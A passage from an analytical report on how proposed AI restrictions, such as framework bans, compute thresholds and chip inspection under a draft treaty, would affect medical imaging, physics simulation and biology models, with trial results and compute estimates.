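A scale limit or component control would hardly affect this work, because most of these networks train on one or a few GPUs.

### What one good product achieves

The best evidence that such software helps patients comes from MASAI, a trial of mammography screening at four sites in southwest Sweden. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each examination, which is standard in Europe. In the other group, the software Transpara gave each examination a risk score and marked suspicious spots for the radiologists. One radiologist read examinations with low or intermediate scores, and two read those with high scores. The trial used version 1.7.0 for every woman in this group, so it tested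 a fixed product of the kind that can run without a framework.

| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson, Sartor and colleagues, 2025) reported that radiologists using AI found 29% more cancers per woman screened than those without it, and did 44% fewer readings. The false alarm rate was about the same in both groups.

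Finding more cancers does not necessarily help women, since some grow too slowly to ever cause harm. The researchers therefore followed everyone for two years and counted interval cancers, those diagnosed after a clear screening and before the next one. The rates were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*).

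ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) presents this as a 12% reduction, but it could easily be chance. The 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. What the trial established is that AI-supported screening was not worse by more than 20%, the margin the researchers had set in advance, and it met that test narrowly. The interval cancers in the AI group also included fewer large and aggressive ones, but Gommers and colleagues offer those counts only as a description.

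Over the screening and the two years after it, doctors diagnosed 420 cancers in the AI group and 355 in the control group. Random assignment should have made the true numbers nearly equal, so most of the 65 extra cases are probably cancers that would otherwise have appeared later, or never. They also inflate the measured sensitivity, the share of all diagnosed cancers that screening found. The next screening round should help separate early detection from overdiagnosis. The trial also took place in one country with one type of mammography machine, and its radiologists were fairly experienced, which ecancer lists as limits.

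The reduction in readings is much more certain. Many Swedish regions have already begun using AI in screening, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

### Where faster reading changed nothing

In a trial at five English hospital trusts, AI sped up the reporting of chest X-rays but did not clearly speed up lung cancer diagnosis. Woznitza, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*, analysed 93,326 X-rays requested by family doctors. On randomly chosen days, software moved the X-rays it judged abnormal to the front of the radiologists' queue. Radiologists reported on the typical X-ray in 34 hours on those days, compared with 47 on other days. But the median wait for a CT scan was 53 days either way. The median time to a lung cancer diagnosis was 44 days with the reordered queue and 46 without,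 a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Faster reports didn't shorten the queues for scanners and appointments. "The bottleneck isn't the reporting; it's everything that happens next", Woznitza told UCLH (2026), the London hospital trust that led the study. In an earlier study by members of the same team, a radiographer read each X-ray immediately and sent suspicious cases for a CT scan the same day, which cut the median time to diagnosis from 63 days to 32 without AI.

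The software's findings were available on all days, so the trial tested only the reordering, not whether the software helps radiologists to spot cancers. The software and the radiologists disagreed on 30% of the X-rays. Experts found something that needed action in 4,994 of the 26,505 disagreements they reviewed, or 19% (the paper's abstract gives 24%, but that figure also counts 1,756 cases that nobody reviewed). In 53 of the 558 patients with cancer, the software had flagged an X-ray that the radiologist called normal, and half of these patients waited more than 106 days for a diagnosis.

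Most devices have no trial of either kind. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, could link only 34 of the devices the FDA had authorised by December 2025 to a registered prospective trial. In radiology the share was 0.3%, according to AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes*. Some of these products may help a great deal and others may only save technicians' time, which is also useful, but nobody can say how much patients would lose without most of them.

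### Radiologists as the fallback

Without the software, radiologists would go back to reading every scan unaided. The change would be less drastic than in protein structure prediction, because radiologists have never stopped reading scans. Every mammogram in the MASAI trial had at least one human reader, and Jessie Gommers, the first author of the trial's final paper, told ecancer that the results do not support replacing radiologists.

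A region that gave up the software would struggle to find enough radiologists to read its mammograms. In the MASAI trial, radiologists did about 115 readings per 100 women with AI and 207 without, so the region would need 80% more readings. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* reports that a shortage of breast radiologists already makes double reading hard to sustain in several countries. A German study, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, predicts more work because recent guidelines extend screening to women in their forties and early seventies.

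Without AI, places with too few radiologists for double reading would have to accept a single unaided reader, longer gaps between screenings, or a backlog. MASAI compared AI with two radiologists, so its results probably understate what these places would lose.

People who read scans may also lose some skill while working with AI. Budzyń and colleagues reported in 2025 that after Polish endoscopists got used to AI in colonoscopy, their detection rate for precancerous growths fell from 28% to 22% when they worked without it. The study was observational and concerned a different task, so it only suggests that radiologists could face a similar risk.

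Radiotherapy departments can also fall back on older software that needs no neural network. It stretches a reference scan, on which an expert has already outlined the organs, to fit the patient's scan, then copies the outlines across. This works tolerably for organs, which are in roughly the same place in everyone. It can't find a tumour, because the reference scan has none in that place, so a doctor would have to outline the tumour by hand.

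## How does physics simulation depend on the frameworks?

Many physicists could work as before without PyTorch and JAX, while others would lose the program they use every day, depending on which of three kinds of code they run. Classical codes solve the equations of a physical system with hand-written routines, mostly in Fortran or C++. Differentiable simulators solve the same kind of equations but are written in JAX or PyTorch, so that the software can compute how the result depends on every input. Learned models replace some or all of the equations with a model fitted to data.

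| Kind of code | Example | What it needs | Under a framework ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical code | OpenFOAM, for air flow around cars | Chips, compilers and numerical libraries | No change |
| Differentiable simulator | TORAX, for fusion plasmas | JAX, even without a neural network | Stops without a licence or a rewrite |
| Learned model | UMA, for forces between atoms | A framework for training and usually for running | Mostly stops without a licence |

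### Codes that need no framework

To compute the air flow around a car, an engineer divides the surrounding air into millions of cells. OpenFOAM, an open-source C++ package, then adjusts the velocity and pressure in every cell until mass and momentum balance. It runs on ordinary processors, and *Cost-Accuracy Trade-offs* (Huang and Stuart, 2026) used up to 256 processor cores with about 100,000 cells on each.

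Lattice physicists compute the behaviour of quarks on a four-dimensional grid, and most of the work is solving huge systems of linear equations. Many of them use GPUs, with kernels from QUDA, a library that NVIDIA develops for this purpose. They depend on the chips and on CUDA, but not on PyTorch.

Molecular dynamics codes simulate the motion of atoms. LAMMPS, popular in materials science, and GROMACS, popular for proteins, compute the force on every atom from a formula, move each atom forward by about a femtosecond (a millionth of a billionth of a second), and repeat this millions of times. The formulas are fast to compute, but someone has to fit them to each material, and most cannot describe chemical bonds that form or break.

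A classical code can stay useful for decades once physicists have validated it, according to *Scientific software development in the AI era* (2025), a review of software for soft matter physics. Learned models need more upkeep because the data and hardware keep changing. A development freeze would therefore matter little to classical codes.

### A fusion simulator in JAX

A tokamak is a ring-shaped machine that holds a hot plasma with magnetic fields so that atomic nuclei can fuse. Before each pulse, its operators decide how to raise the electric current and when to switch on the heating. They simulate the plan first, because a badly planned pulse can damage the machine.

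*TORAX* (Citrin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2024) presents a simulator for this work, written in JAX at Google DeepMind. It computes how the ion temperature, the electron temperature, the particle density and the current vary from the centre of the plasma to its edge. Each follows an equation much like the one for the metal rod, but the four affect one another, and heat escapes faster where the temperature falls steeply.

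TORAX can advance the plasma by searching for a new state that satisfies the equations at the end of each time step. This allows longer steps than the method in the rod example, which would need tiny steps to keep the plasma calculation stable. JAX supplies the derivatives that the search needs, as it does in the solver for chemical reactions.

Derivatives also help with planning. If a plan has 50 settings, such as the heating power at 50 moments, a planner can learn how to improve all of them from one simulation and one backward sweep.

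None of this involves a neural network. TORAX can include networks that approximate slower turbulence calculations, and JAX makes them easy to connect, but the simulator would need JAX even without them.

Citrin and colleagues checked TORAX against RAPTOR, an established code, and the two agreed. *TokaGrad* (2026) then checked a newer differentiable simulator against TORAX, and the results were consistent for a plasma in its ordinary state. TokaGrad also simulates the jump to high confinement, in which the plasma suddenly holds its heat much better. TORAX did not yet handle that jump in the same differentiable way.

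Without JAX, fusion researchers would still have RAPTOR and other older codes. They could also get derivatives from tools that predate the deep learning frameworks, such as ADIFOR and Tapenade, which read a Fortran program and write a second program that computes its derivatives. Stochastic Lifestyle's *The Essential Tools of Scientific Machine Learning (Scientific ML)*, an early blog post, praises such tools for scientific code but notes that they have very little support for neural networks. Someone would also have to rewrite TORAX in Fortran before using these tools on it.

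### Learning the forces between atoms

To simulate a reaction, chemists can compute the forces on the atoms from quantum mechanics instead of a formula. The usual method is density functional theory (DFT), which estimates the energy of the electrons around a given arrangement of nuclei. Its running time grows with the cube of the number of atoms, so twice as many atoms take eight times as long. One calculation can take hours, and a simulation would need one for each of its millions of steps.

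A machine-learned interatomic potential is a model fitted to the results of such calculations. It takes the positions and elements of the atoms and returns their energy, usually in less than a second. Wood, Dzamba and colleagues (2025), in *UMA*, trained a family of potentials at Meta on nearly 500 million arrangements of atoms, including crystals, molecules and catalysts. Each atom in UMA starts with a list of numbers that depends on its element. Atoms less than 6 ångströms apart then repeatedly exchange information and update their lists. The network turns each atom's final list into an energy and adds up the energies.

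The force on an atom is the rate at which the total energy falls as the atom moves. The framework computes it by automatic differentiation with respect to the atoms' positions instead of the model's parameters.

Suppose a simple model gives two atoms a distance *r* apart the energy *a*(*r* − 1)², in electronvolts and ångströms, and the parameter *a* is currently 5. At a distance of 1.2, the energy is 0.2. Its derivative with respect to *r* is 2 × 5 × 0.2 = 2, so the atoms attract each other with a force of 2. If DFT gives a force of 3, the squared error is (3 − 0.4*a*)², which is 1 at *a* = 5. The derivative of this error with respect to *a* is −0.8, so raising *a* reduces the error, which reaches zero at *a* = 7.5.

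The example differentiates twice, first to get the force and then to improve the parameter. The second differentiation takes a lot of computation when a network has millions of parameters, so Wood and colleagues trained UMA in two stages. The network first predicted the forces directly, which requires differentiating only once. They then removed that output and continued training with forces derived from the energy. These forces conserve energy, so the simulated material does not heat up or cool down without a physical reason.

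Running the finished potential also requires derivatives at every step of the simulation. AIFS and the tumour-outlining networks don't need derivatives once trained, so an inference engine is enough to run them. To run a potential on an inference engine, the developer would have to export the derivative calculation along with the model or write it by hand.

### How fast and accurate the potentials are

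UMA-S-1.2, a small version that Wood and colleagues added in March 2026, computes 24 steps per second for 1,000 atoms on one NVIDIA H100, or about two nanoseconds of simulated time per day. Its average error on new crystals is 17 thousandths of an electronvolt (meV) per atom, within the 10 to 20 that Wood and colleagues consider good enough for practical use. For molecules of unfamiliar composition, the error is 44 meV, just above the target of 43. For gases in metal-organic frameworks, porous crystals that might capture carbon dioxide from the air, the error is about 300 meV, three times the target. Meta has since released UMA-S-1.2.1, which is slightly more accurate on polymers, according to *Radial Kernel Attention for Global Feature Exchange* (2026).

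Other developers have concentrated on speed. Hänseroth and Dreßler (2026), in *ILMlip*, timed several potentials simulating 10,000 copper atoms on one NVIDIA B200 GPU. At the speed they measured, a medium-sized MACE model, one of the most widely used potentials, would take about nine days to simulate a nanosecond. The table gives the equivalent times for some faster models.

| Model | Software that runs it | Time for one nanosecond | Average force error (meV per ångström) |
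|---|---|---|---|
| ILMlip, smallest | JAX with special kernels | 14 minutes | 123 |
| DPA-4.1C | DeePMD-kit with a hand-written kernel | 45 minutes | 105 |
| NEP89 | GPUMD, its own engine | 76 minutes | 270 |
| ILMlip, largest | JAX with special kernels | 5.4 hours | 67 |

Hänseroth and Dreßler developed ILMlip. The errors come from slightly different tests, so small differences between them mean little. The table also omits that ILMlip's small versions predict heat conduction poorly and that ILMlip underestimates the density of molten salts by 11 to 18%.

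Training these models can take very little computing. One of the small ILMlip versions took 6.9 GPU-hours to train. It scored 0.788 out of 1 on Matbench Discovery, a benchmark that tests whether a model can pick out the stable crystals among about 250,000 candidates. The leader in November 2026 scored 0.935 and took 3,600 GPU-hours to train. UMA is much larger. Wood and colleagues budgeted about 10²² operations for pretraining, the level at which MIRI's draft treaty would require approval, and split the model across GPUs using methods that language model developers also use.

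### A potential trained without a framework

NEP89 shows that researchers can train a useful potential without PyTorch or JAX. Its developers fit the parameters with an evolution strategy, which takes no derivatives with respect to the parameters. Instead, it tries many random variations of them and shifts towards the ones that give smaller errors. The developers also derived the force formulas by hand. *Advances in modeling complex materials* (2025) reports that both training and simulation run in GPUMD, a specialised program for GPUs.

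The model covers 89 elements and has about a million parameters. In *NEP89*, Liang, Xu and colleagues (2025) compared it with MACE-MP-0 and two other older potentials on nine properties, such as the stiffness of crystals and the energy of different forms of ice. NEP89 was about as accurate as the others overall and better at predicting the density of water. But its force errors are more than twice those of the newer DPA-4.1C, which has fewer than half as many parameters. Training by random variation would probably not scale to a model like UMA, because it is an inefficient way to search hundreds of millions of parameters.

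A framework ban would thus set universal potentials back by a few years of progress, but not end them. Researchers could also return to potentials for a single material, some of which need no neural network. SNAP, for example, describes each atom's surroundings with a fixed set of numbers and can fit the energy as a weighted sum of them. Yan and Huerta (2026) mention in *Isothermal–Isobaric Molecular Dynamics with a Foundation Interatomic Potential in LAMMPS* that SNAP made an earlier simulation of 20 billion carbon atoms possible. But researchers have to repeat the quantum calculations and the fitting for every new material.

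### How PyTorch enters LAMMPS and GROMACS

LAMMPS and GROMACS are still classical C++ codes, but both can now pass the force calculation to PyTorch. Sandia National Laboratories, which does much of LAMMPS's development, added support for PyTorch models during a project on materials for fusion reactor walls. LAMMPS can read simple models, including small neural networks, from text files without a framework, but it loads model files ending in `.pt` with PyTorch, according to LAMMPS's *pair_style mliap command*. The user only has to name the file in the input script, as MACE's instructions show, so a chemist can depend on PyTorch without writing any PyTorch code.

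Yan and Huerta connected the UMA potential to LAMMPS through LibTorch, the C++ version of PyTorch. The potential took 99.99% of the computing time in their simulations, and LAMMPS did little besides move the atoms. Eight NVIDIA H200s could hold 47,000 atoms of table salt and would need about six days to simulate a nanosecond. Thirty-two Intel machines could hold 779,000 atoms but would need about 140 days. Extra machines add memory but don't make each step faster, because every chip must collect information about all the atoms several times per step. On NVIDIA hardware the chips do this through NCCL, the same library used to train language models on Perlmutter and Alps. Component control that covered such libraries would limit the size of these simulations.

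A GROMACS user can apply a neural potential to a small part of a system, such as a drug molecule, and classical formulas to the protein and water around it. This feature requires LibTorch and accepts only PyTorch models in TorchScript format, according to GROMACS's *Neural Network Potentials*. The 2026 version also supports MACE-type models and AMD chips, according to GROMACS's list of new features. If LibTorch is missing, the build process replaces it with an empty placeholder, as the GROMACS source code shows, so a framework ban would remove the neural option but leave classical simulation working as usual.

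The connection also makes GROMACS users depend on decisions by PyTorch's developers, who deprecated TorchScript in version 2.10 and recommend a different format, according to PyTorch. GROMACS's developers will probably have to rewrite their interface. Some models already don't work with it. AIMNet2, a potential for molecules, cannot run in GROMACS, partly because TorchScript rejects some of its code, according to Isayev Lab's *GROMACS (NNPot)*. A development freeze would spare GROMACS's developers the rewrite, but it would also stop PyTorch's developers from improving the replacement.

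### Are learned fluid solvers really faster?

Researchers have published many learned models that solve the equations of fluid flow hundreds or thousands of times faster than standard methods, but most of these speed-ups come from unfair comparisons. In *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, McGreivy and Hakim (2024) found 82 articles that compared the speed of a learned solver with that of a standard one, 76 of which reported that the learned solver was better. They judged that 60 of the 76 (79%) used a weak baseline and 14 made a fair comparison, and they had doubts about the other two.

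They required the two solvers in a fair comparison to have either the same accuracy or the same running time, and the standard solver to be efficient for the problem. Accuracy matters because a standard solver can also run faster if it is allowed larger errors. In a two-dimensional flow, as in a weather model, the work grows roughly with the cube of the resolution, so halving the resolution three times cuts the work about 500-fold. A network with the accuracy of the coarse simulation can therefore look 500 times faster than the fine simulation without being any better than the coarse one.

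McGreivy and Hakim repeated ten of the comparisons with stronger baselines, and the standard method did better in seven. The speed advantage of the Fourier neural operator, a popular network that represents a flow as a sum of waves, fell from a thousandfold to sevenfold. Google's JAX-CFD hybrid, with a reported 80-fold speed-up (see the section on weather and climate), was slightly slower than a standard method that also represents the flow as waves.

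Their search ended in April 2023 and covered only fluid-related equations. They left out weather and climate, so their result does not undermine AIFS, which ECMWF compared with one of the best physics models in the world. They also left out physics-informed neural networks, which learn to satisfy the equations directly, because standard methods were already known to be faster.

In newer, fairer comparisons, learned solvers have a smaller but real role. Huang and Stuart tested neural operators on underground water flow, a turbulent two-dimensional fluid and the air pressure on cars. They did not count the computation needed for training, which favours the networks. The networks were faster in all three tests when moderate accuracy was enough, but standard solvers did better when the user needed high accuracy.

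In the underground flow test, the network was slightly faster than the standard solver on ordinary processors and about ten times faster again on a GPU. The solver ran on a single processor core, so part of the network's advantage comes from the hardware. When Huang and Stuart increased the training data from 1,000 examples to 8,000, the network's error only fell from 0.9% to 0.5%.

Training time matters a great deal to anyone who needs a limited number of simulations. Suppose a standard solver takes one second per problem, and a network needs 1,000 solved examples plus training that takes as long as 5,000 more solves. If the trained network answers in a hundredth of a second, it starts to save time after about 6,060 problems. If it answered ten times faster with the same training time, that figure would fall only to about 6,006.

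Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Classical, Machine Learning, and Hybrid Solvers for Partial Differential Equations*, measured this break-even point for underground flow. A network with errors below 1% had to solve more than 30,000 problems before it saved time overall, and about 900,000 on a finer grid. They also recalculated the speedup for the main application in the original Fourier neural operator paper. The network was 440 times faster per problem, but only about 1.5 times faster when they included the time spent generating data and training.

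A framework ban would therefore harm fluid dynamics much less than the published speed-ups suggest. Groups that run one flow simulation at a time would lose almost nothing, while those that screen hundreds of thousands of designs at moderate accuracy would lose a useful tool. Materials science would lose more, because learned potentials replace DFT, and no classical formula is as accurate as they are across many materials at a similar speed.

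### Engineering at industrial scale

Even where derivatives would help, the frameworks often suit industrial work poorly. *Pipeline-level differentiable programming for the real world* (Rehmann et al., 2025) argues that machine learning frameworks are "rarely designed for, nor tested on, practical science and engineering systems". To design a machine part, a company may use one program to draw the shape, another to divide it into cells and a third to compute the stresses. Different teams wrote these programs in different languages, and they may run on different computers. JAX and PyTorch can automatically differentiate a program only if they can trace it from beginning to end.

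Rehmann and colleagues offer a solution called Tesseract, which puts each program in a container with a standard way to request its derivatives. Their example searches for a stiff shape for a structure. The drawing program could not supply derivatives, so they estimated them by making small changes to its inputs, and JAX combined the results with the derivatives from the stress calculation. Although they are promoting their own software and call the example synthetic, the obstacle they describe is real.

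Frameworks that record every operation can also be slow on the small, irregular calculations common in chemistry. The Stochastic Lifestyle post points out that recording takes little time compared with a large matrix multiplication, but can take longer than the arithmetic when each step handles only a few numbers. Compilers such as JAX's have since reduced this problem. When the post appeared, its author knew of no equation solvers built on JAX, but TORAX and JAX-CFD are now two examples.

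A car maker that runs OpenFOAM would thus lose little today if a government banned the frameworks. It would mainly lose the chance to optimise a whole design with automatic derivatives, a method that engineers have hardly tested at industrial scale, according to Rehmann and colleagues.

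## Which scientific work would cross limits on chips and training compute?

Limits on training compute and chips would affect scientists even if PyTorch and JAX stayed legal. Most scientific models use too little training compute for any current proposal to prohibit them, but at least two large models of proteins and DNA exceed the limit in MIRI's draft treaty. The draft's chip rules would affect more scientific work, because they would put supercomputers under inspection, including those that only run simulations.

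### Estimating training compute

The usual estimate multiplies four numbers:

training compute = chips × peak operations per second per chip × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the fraction of peak speed that the training program achieves. It is usually well below 1 because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or other chips.

ECMWF trained the 2024 version of its weather model AIFS for about a week on 64 NVIDIA A100s, each of which does at most 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second. At full speed for a week (604,800 seconds), the run would have used 64 × 312 × 10¹² × 604,800 ≈ 1.2 × 10²² operations, slightly more than the 10²² at which the draft requires approval. At 50% utilisation, it would have used 6 × 10²¹ and needed no approval.

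The draft's example uses the same formula. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s would perform 10²² operations in about a week, assuming 8-bit arithmetic and 50% utilisation. Scientists more often train with 16-bit numbers, which an H100 processes half as fast, so they would need about two weeks. At the same utilisation, 16 H100s could train AIFS in about nine days, and the group that owned them would need neither approval nor a monitored data centre.

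Some developers publish the size of the model and the amount of data instead of the number of chips and days of training. For models built like language models, the number of training operations is then approximately 6 × parameters × tokens, where a token is a unit of data such as an amino acid or a DNA base. For each token, the forward sweep uses roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, and the backward sweep uses about four more operations.

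### Twelve scientific models

The table applies these formulas to models from several fields. An asterisk marks a figure that the developers published. The other figures are calculated from the third column. Those based on chips and time are upper bounds because they assume full utilisation.

| Model | Field | Basis | Operations | Under MIRI's draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned fluid solver | Physics | One A100 for a day (assumed) | 3 × 10¹⁹ | No approval needed |
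| ILMlip, a small version | Materials | 6.9 GPU-hours | Below 10²⁰ | No approval needed |
| nnU-Net | Medical imaging | 20 networks, two A100-days each (assumed) | 10²¹ | No approval needed |
| AlphaFold 2 | Proteins | 128 TPU v3 cores, 11 days | 7.5 × 10²¹ | No approval needed |
| UMA | Materials | Pretraining budget | 10²²* | Borderline |
| AIFS (2024) | Weather | 64 A100s, one week | 1.2 × 10²² | Borderline |
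| GraphCast | Weather | 32 TPU v4 chips, four weeks | 2.1 × 10²² | Borderline |
| AlphaFold 3 | Proteins | 256 A100s, 20 days | 1.4 × 10²³ | Needs approval |
| OpenDDE | Proteins | 414,000 chip-hours | 5 × 10²³ | Needs approval |
| xTrimoPGLM | Proteins | 100 billion parameters, 1 trillion tokens | 6 × 10²³ | Needs approval |
| ESM3 | Proteins | 98 billion parameters | 1.07 × 10²⁴* | Prohibited without an exception |
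| Evo 2 | DNA | 40 billion parameters, 9.3 trillion tokens | 2.2 × 10²⁴ | Prohibited without an exception |

None of these models reaches 10²⁵ training operations, the threshold at which the pause in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would begin. Evo 2 used less than a quarter of that.

The count may include more than the final training run, however. The draft's definition of a training run includes "large-scale hyperparameter searches", in which developers train many versions of a model to find the best settings. Suppose a weather centre trains 20 trial versions of AIFS at 6 × 10²¹ operations each. If the authority treated them as one run, the total would be 1.2 × 10²³ and the centre would need approval. With 200 versions the total would pass 10²⁴, and the search would be illegal without an exception. The draft does not define "large-scale", and that omission could matter more to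 weather centres than the threshold.

Scientists who adapt an existing model would rarely come near a limit. *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, a 2026 review by Epoch AI, which tracks AI development, found that 253 of 1,196 recent biology models were adapted from other models, most often from the protein model ESM-2. The largest ESM-2 has 15 billion parameters. Training it further with ten passes over a million proteins of 300 amino acids each would take about 3 × 10²⁰ operations, far below the draft's limit of 10²³.

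### ESM3 and Evo 2

ESM3 was trained on the sequences, structures and functions of proteins, and it can propose new ones. Its largest version exceeds the draft's limit by only 7%. Evo 2, from the nonprofit Arc Institute, was trained on DNA. It can estimate whether a mutation is harmful and write new sequences. BioAtlas' *AIDO Cell 1.0*, a page in an online directory of biology models, lists Evo 2's training data as 9.3 trillion DNA base pairs. The token formula is less exact for Evo 2 because its network is not a standard transformer, but Evo 2 would fall below the limit only if the formula overstated the total by more than a factor of two.

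The draft would let biologists keep running both models but prohibit them from training successors of the same size, for example on newly sequenced genomes, unless the authority granted an exception. They could apply to train smaller ones. Arc's 7-billion-parameter version of Evo 2 was trained on 2.4 trillion bases, which comes to about 10²³ operations.

None of the 2026 models in the table used more than 10²⁴ FLOP in training. OpenDDE comes closest, with at most half that. Epoch AI's review gives 10²⁴ as the top of the range for biology models, about a hundredth of what frontier AI uses. But developers reported enough to estimate compute for only a small share of the 1,196 models, and drug companies publish little about their in-house models, so a larger model may exist.

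A cap would probably slow biology less than the size of Evo 2 suggests. Epoch AI considers the supply and quality of data a bigger obstacle than compute. *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage* (Villalobos and Atanasov) found that biology models grew quickly between 2017 and 2021 and then much more slowly. The cap would mainly affect models built like chatbots, such as protein language models. According to Epoch AI, the largest of these use about ten times as much training compute as specialised models like AlphaFold.

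There is a case for exempting both models. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) calls compute an imperfect proxy for risk and notes that some models with high training compute may be of little concern. A model that only processes DNA seems a good example if the concern is superintelligence.

Biological weapons are a separate concern from superintelligence. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, set a reporting threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained on biological sequences, according to Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives*. The threshold for other models was 10²⁶. The developers of Evo 2 and of the open version of ESM3 also removed some viral sequences from the training data to reduce the risk of misuse. An authority set up to prevent superintelligence might refuse an exception for Evo 2's successor because it could help someone design a dangerous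 virus.

### Which clusters would be inspected

The chip rules apply whether or not anyone trains a model. The limit for an unmonitored cluster is 16 H100s, equivalent to about 51 A100s. A university could run six servers of eight A100s each without monitoring, but a seventh would put it over the limit.

Chips in the same building count together even if nobody has connected them. One of the draft's examples is three servers in one building, each with eight H100s. If three laboratories each owned one of those servers, they would have a monitored cluster between them and 120 days to get it into a declared facility. Scher and colleagues expect that some owners of small clusters would have to move their chips to a larger data centre and use them remotely. They do not consider this onerous, since cloud customers already work that way.

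A computing centre would then have to register its chips and update the registration at least every 90 days. It would need approval to move a chip, normally with 14 days' notice. A broken chip would count as a working one until the authority certified its destruction. For a centre with thousands of GPUs, some of which fail every month, this would mean steady administrative work but would not be a reason to stop doing science.

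The rule would also cover ordinary processors. China's LineShine, the world's fastest supercomputer, has no GPUs, but its peak speed is 2.7 exaflops (2.7 × 10¹⁸ operations per second) in 64-bit arithmetic. Under the draft's weighting by bit length, that equals about 11,000 H100s. Scher and colleagues deliberately draw no sharp line between AI chips and other advanced chips, because people could train a model on either.

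Inspectors could ask operators to declare what each job computes, then rerun some jobs to check. But simulations rarely give exactly the same digits twice. When many chips add up a total, they may add the parts in a different order each time, and each order rounds slightly differently. In a weather simulation, a difference in the last digit grows until, after a few simulated weeks, the storms are in different places. Inspectors would have to accept approximate matches or make the centre run its programs in a slower, reproducible mode. Rerunning 2% of the work on Frontier would also take about a week of machine time every year.

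The draft lets the authority adjust its methods to the likelihood of AI use, so lighter checks may be enough for a machine that runs only simulations. The draft also allows less intrusive inspection at sites that matter for national security. El Capitan, at a US nuclear weapons laboratory, might therefore get fewer foreign inspectors than Perlmutter, which serves open science and runs many AI projects.

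### Why 64-bit arithmetic matters

A 64-bit number holds about 16 decimal digits, a 32-bit number about seven and a 16-bit number about three. Suppose each step of a climate simulation should warm a patch of ocean at 290 kelvin by 0.00001 degrees. In 32-bit arithmetic, the next number above 290 is about 0.00003 higher, so the computer rounds the result back to 290. After a million steps the water should be ten degrees warmer, but the simulated temperature is still 290 kelvin. Near 290, 16-bit numbers are a quarter of a degree apart. Neural networks can be trained with numbers this coarse because each update is already an estimate from a sample of the data.

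If the authority used its power over chip precision to allow only 64-bit arithmetic, the climate example would be unaffected, but many other simulations would slow down. Their programmers now do most of the calculation in faster, less precise arithmetic and use 64-bit arithmetic to correct the results.

For example, suppose a program solves 7*x* = 22 with fast arithmetic that keeps only two digits, and gets *x* = 3.1. In exact arithmetic, 7 × 3.1 = 21.7, which is 0.3 too low. The program then solves 7*d* = 0.3 with the fast arithmetic, gets *d* = 0.043 and corrects *x* to 3.143. Another round gives 3.14286, which is right to six digits, although each division kept only two.

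The organisers of TOP500, a twice-yearly ranking of supercomputers, measure how much this helps. In one test, the supercomputers solve a very large system of linear equations in 64-bit arithmetic, and in another they reach the same accuracy with mixed precision. The results below are from TOP500's *Highlights* (2026).

| Machine | Main chip | 64-bit speed (exaflops) | Mixed-precision speed (exaflops) | Ratio |
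|---|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine, China | LX2 processor | 2.198 | 7.9 | 3.6 |
| Fugaku, Japan | A64FX processor | 0.442 | 2.0 | 4.5 |
| Frontier, US | AMD MI250X | 1.353 | 11.4 | 8.4 |
| El Capitan, US | AMD MI300A | 1.742 | 16.7 | 9.6 |
| CHIE-4, Japan | NVIDIA B200 | 0.135 | 3.3 | 24.4 |

If inspectors limited El Capitan to 64-bit arithmetic, it would solve such equations almost ten times more slowly than it can now. Most programs gain less from mixed precision than this test does, so they would lose less speed. ECMWF has run its physics forecasts in 32-bit arithmetic since 2021, so a 64-bit rule would slow even a conventional weather simulation.

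### Limits on speed, memory and links

The draft's other possible limits, on chip speed, memory bandwidth and links between chips, would affect simulations very differently.

Many simulations use only a small part of a chip's arithmetic speed. Another of the TOP500 tests solves the sparse equations typical of heat and fluid flow, and LineShine reaches only 0.022 exaflops on it, 1% of its speed on the standard test. El Capitan and Frontier do about as badly. The chips spend nearly all their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. A moderate cap on arithmetic speed would therefore barely slow such programs, but a cap on memory bandwidth would slow them almost in proportion.

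Limiting the speed of links between chips would harm scientific simulations just as much. Scher and colleagues point out that training needs much faster links than running a finished model, so slow links could prevent training while still allowing chatbots to run. But suppose each chip in a simulation computes a block of 200 × 200 × 200 cells, with five 64-bit numbers per cell, and takes 10 milliseconds per time step. It then sends the outer layer of cells on all six faces to its neighbours, about 10 megabytes. This takes 0.4 milliseconds over a link of 200 gigabits per second. Over a link of one gigabit per second it takes 77 milliseconds, and the simulation would run about eight times slower.

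The draft also asks governments to avoid housing AI chips with other computers, to make inspections easier. In El Capitan, the ordinary processor cores and the GPU cores share one package and one memory, so nobody could separate them. Even with separate chips, a molecular simulation may pass data between the two types at every step. Weather forecasting would be easier to split, since AIFS needs less than a gigabyte of starting data from the physics system. Scher and colleagues say the separation is not strictly necessary and may cause more trouble than it saves, so this is the least worrying of the chip rules for science.

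### How far science relies on the AI market

In June 2026, 276 of the 500 fastest supercomputers used accelerators, up from 255 six months earlier. Accelerated systems had 86.2% of the list's total performance in November 2025, according to The Next Platform (2025). NVIDIA says its technology is in more than 400 of the 500, but that count includes machines that use only its networking equipment.

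The chipmakers now earn far more from AI companies than from laboratories, and they design their chips accordingly. SoftBank's CHIE-4, which uses NVIDIA's recent B200 chips, is a fifth as fast as El Capitan in mixed precision but only a thirteenth as fast in 64-bit arithmetic. The ratios in the table also depend on how well each team tuned its software, but they are much higher for the B200 than for chips designed with science in mind.

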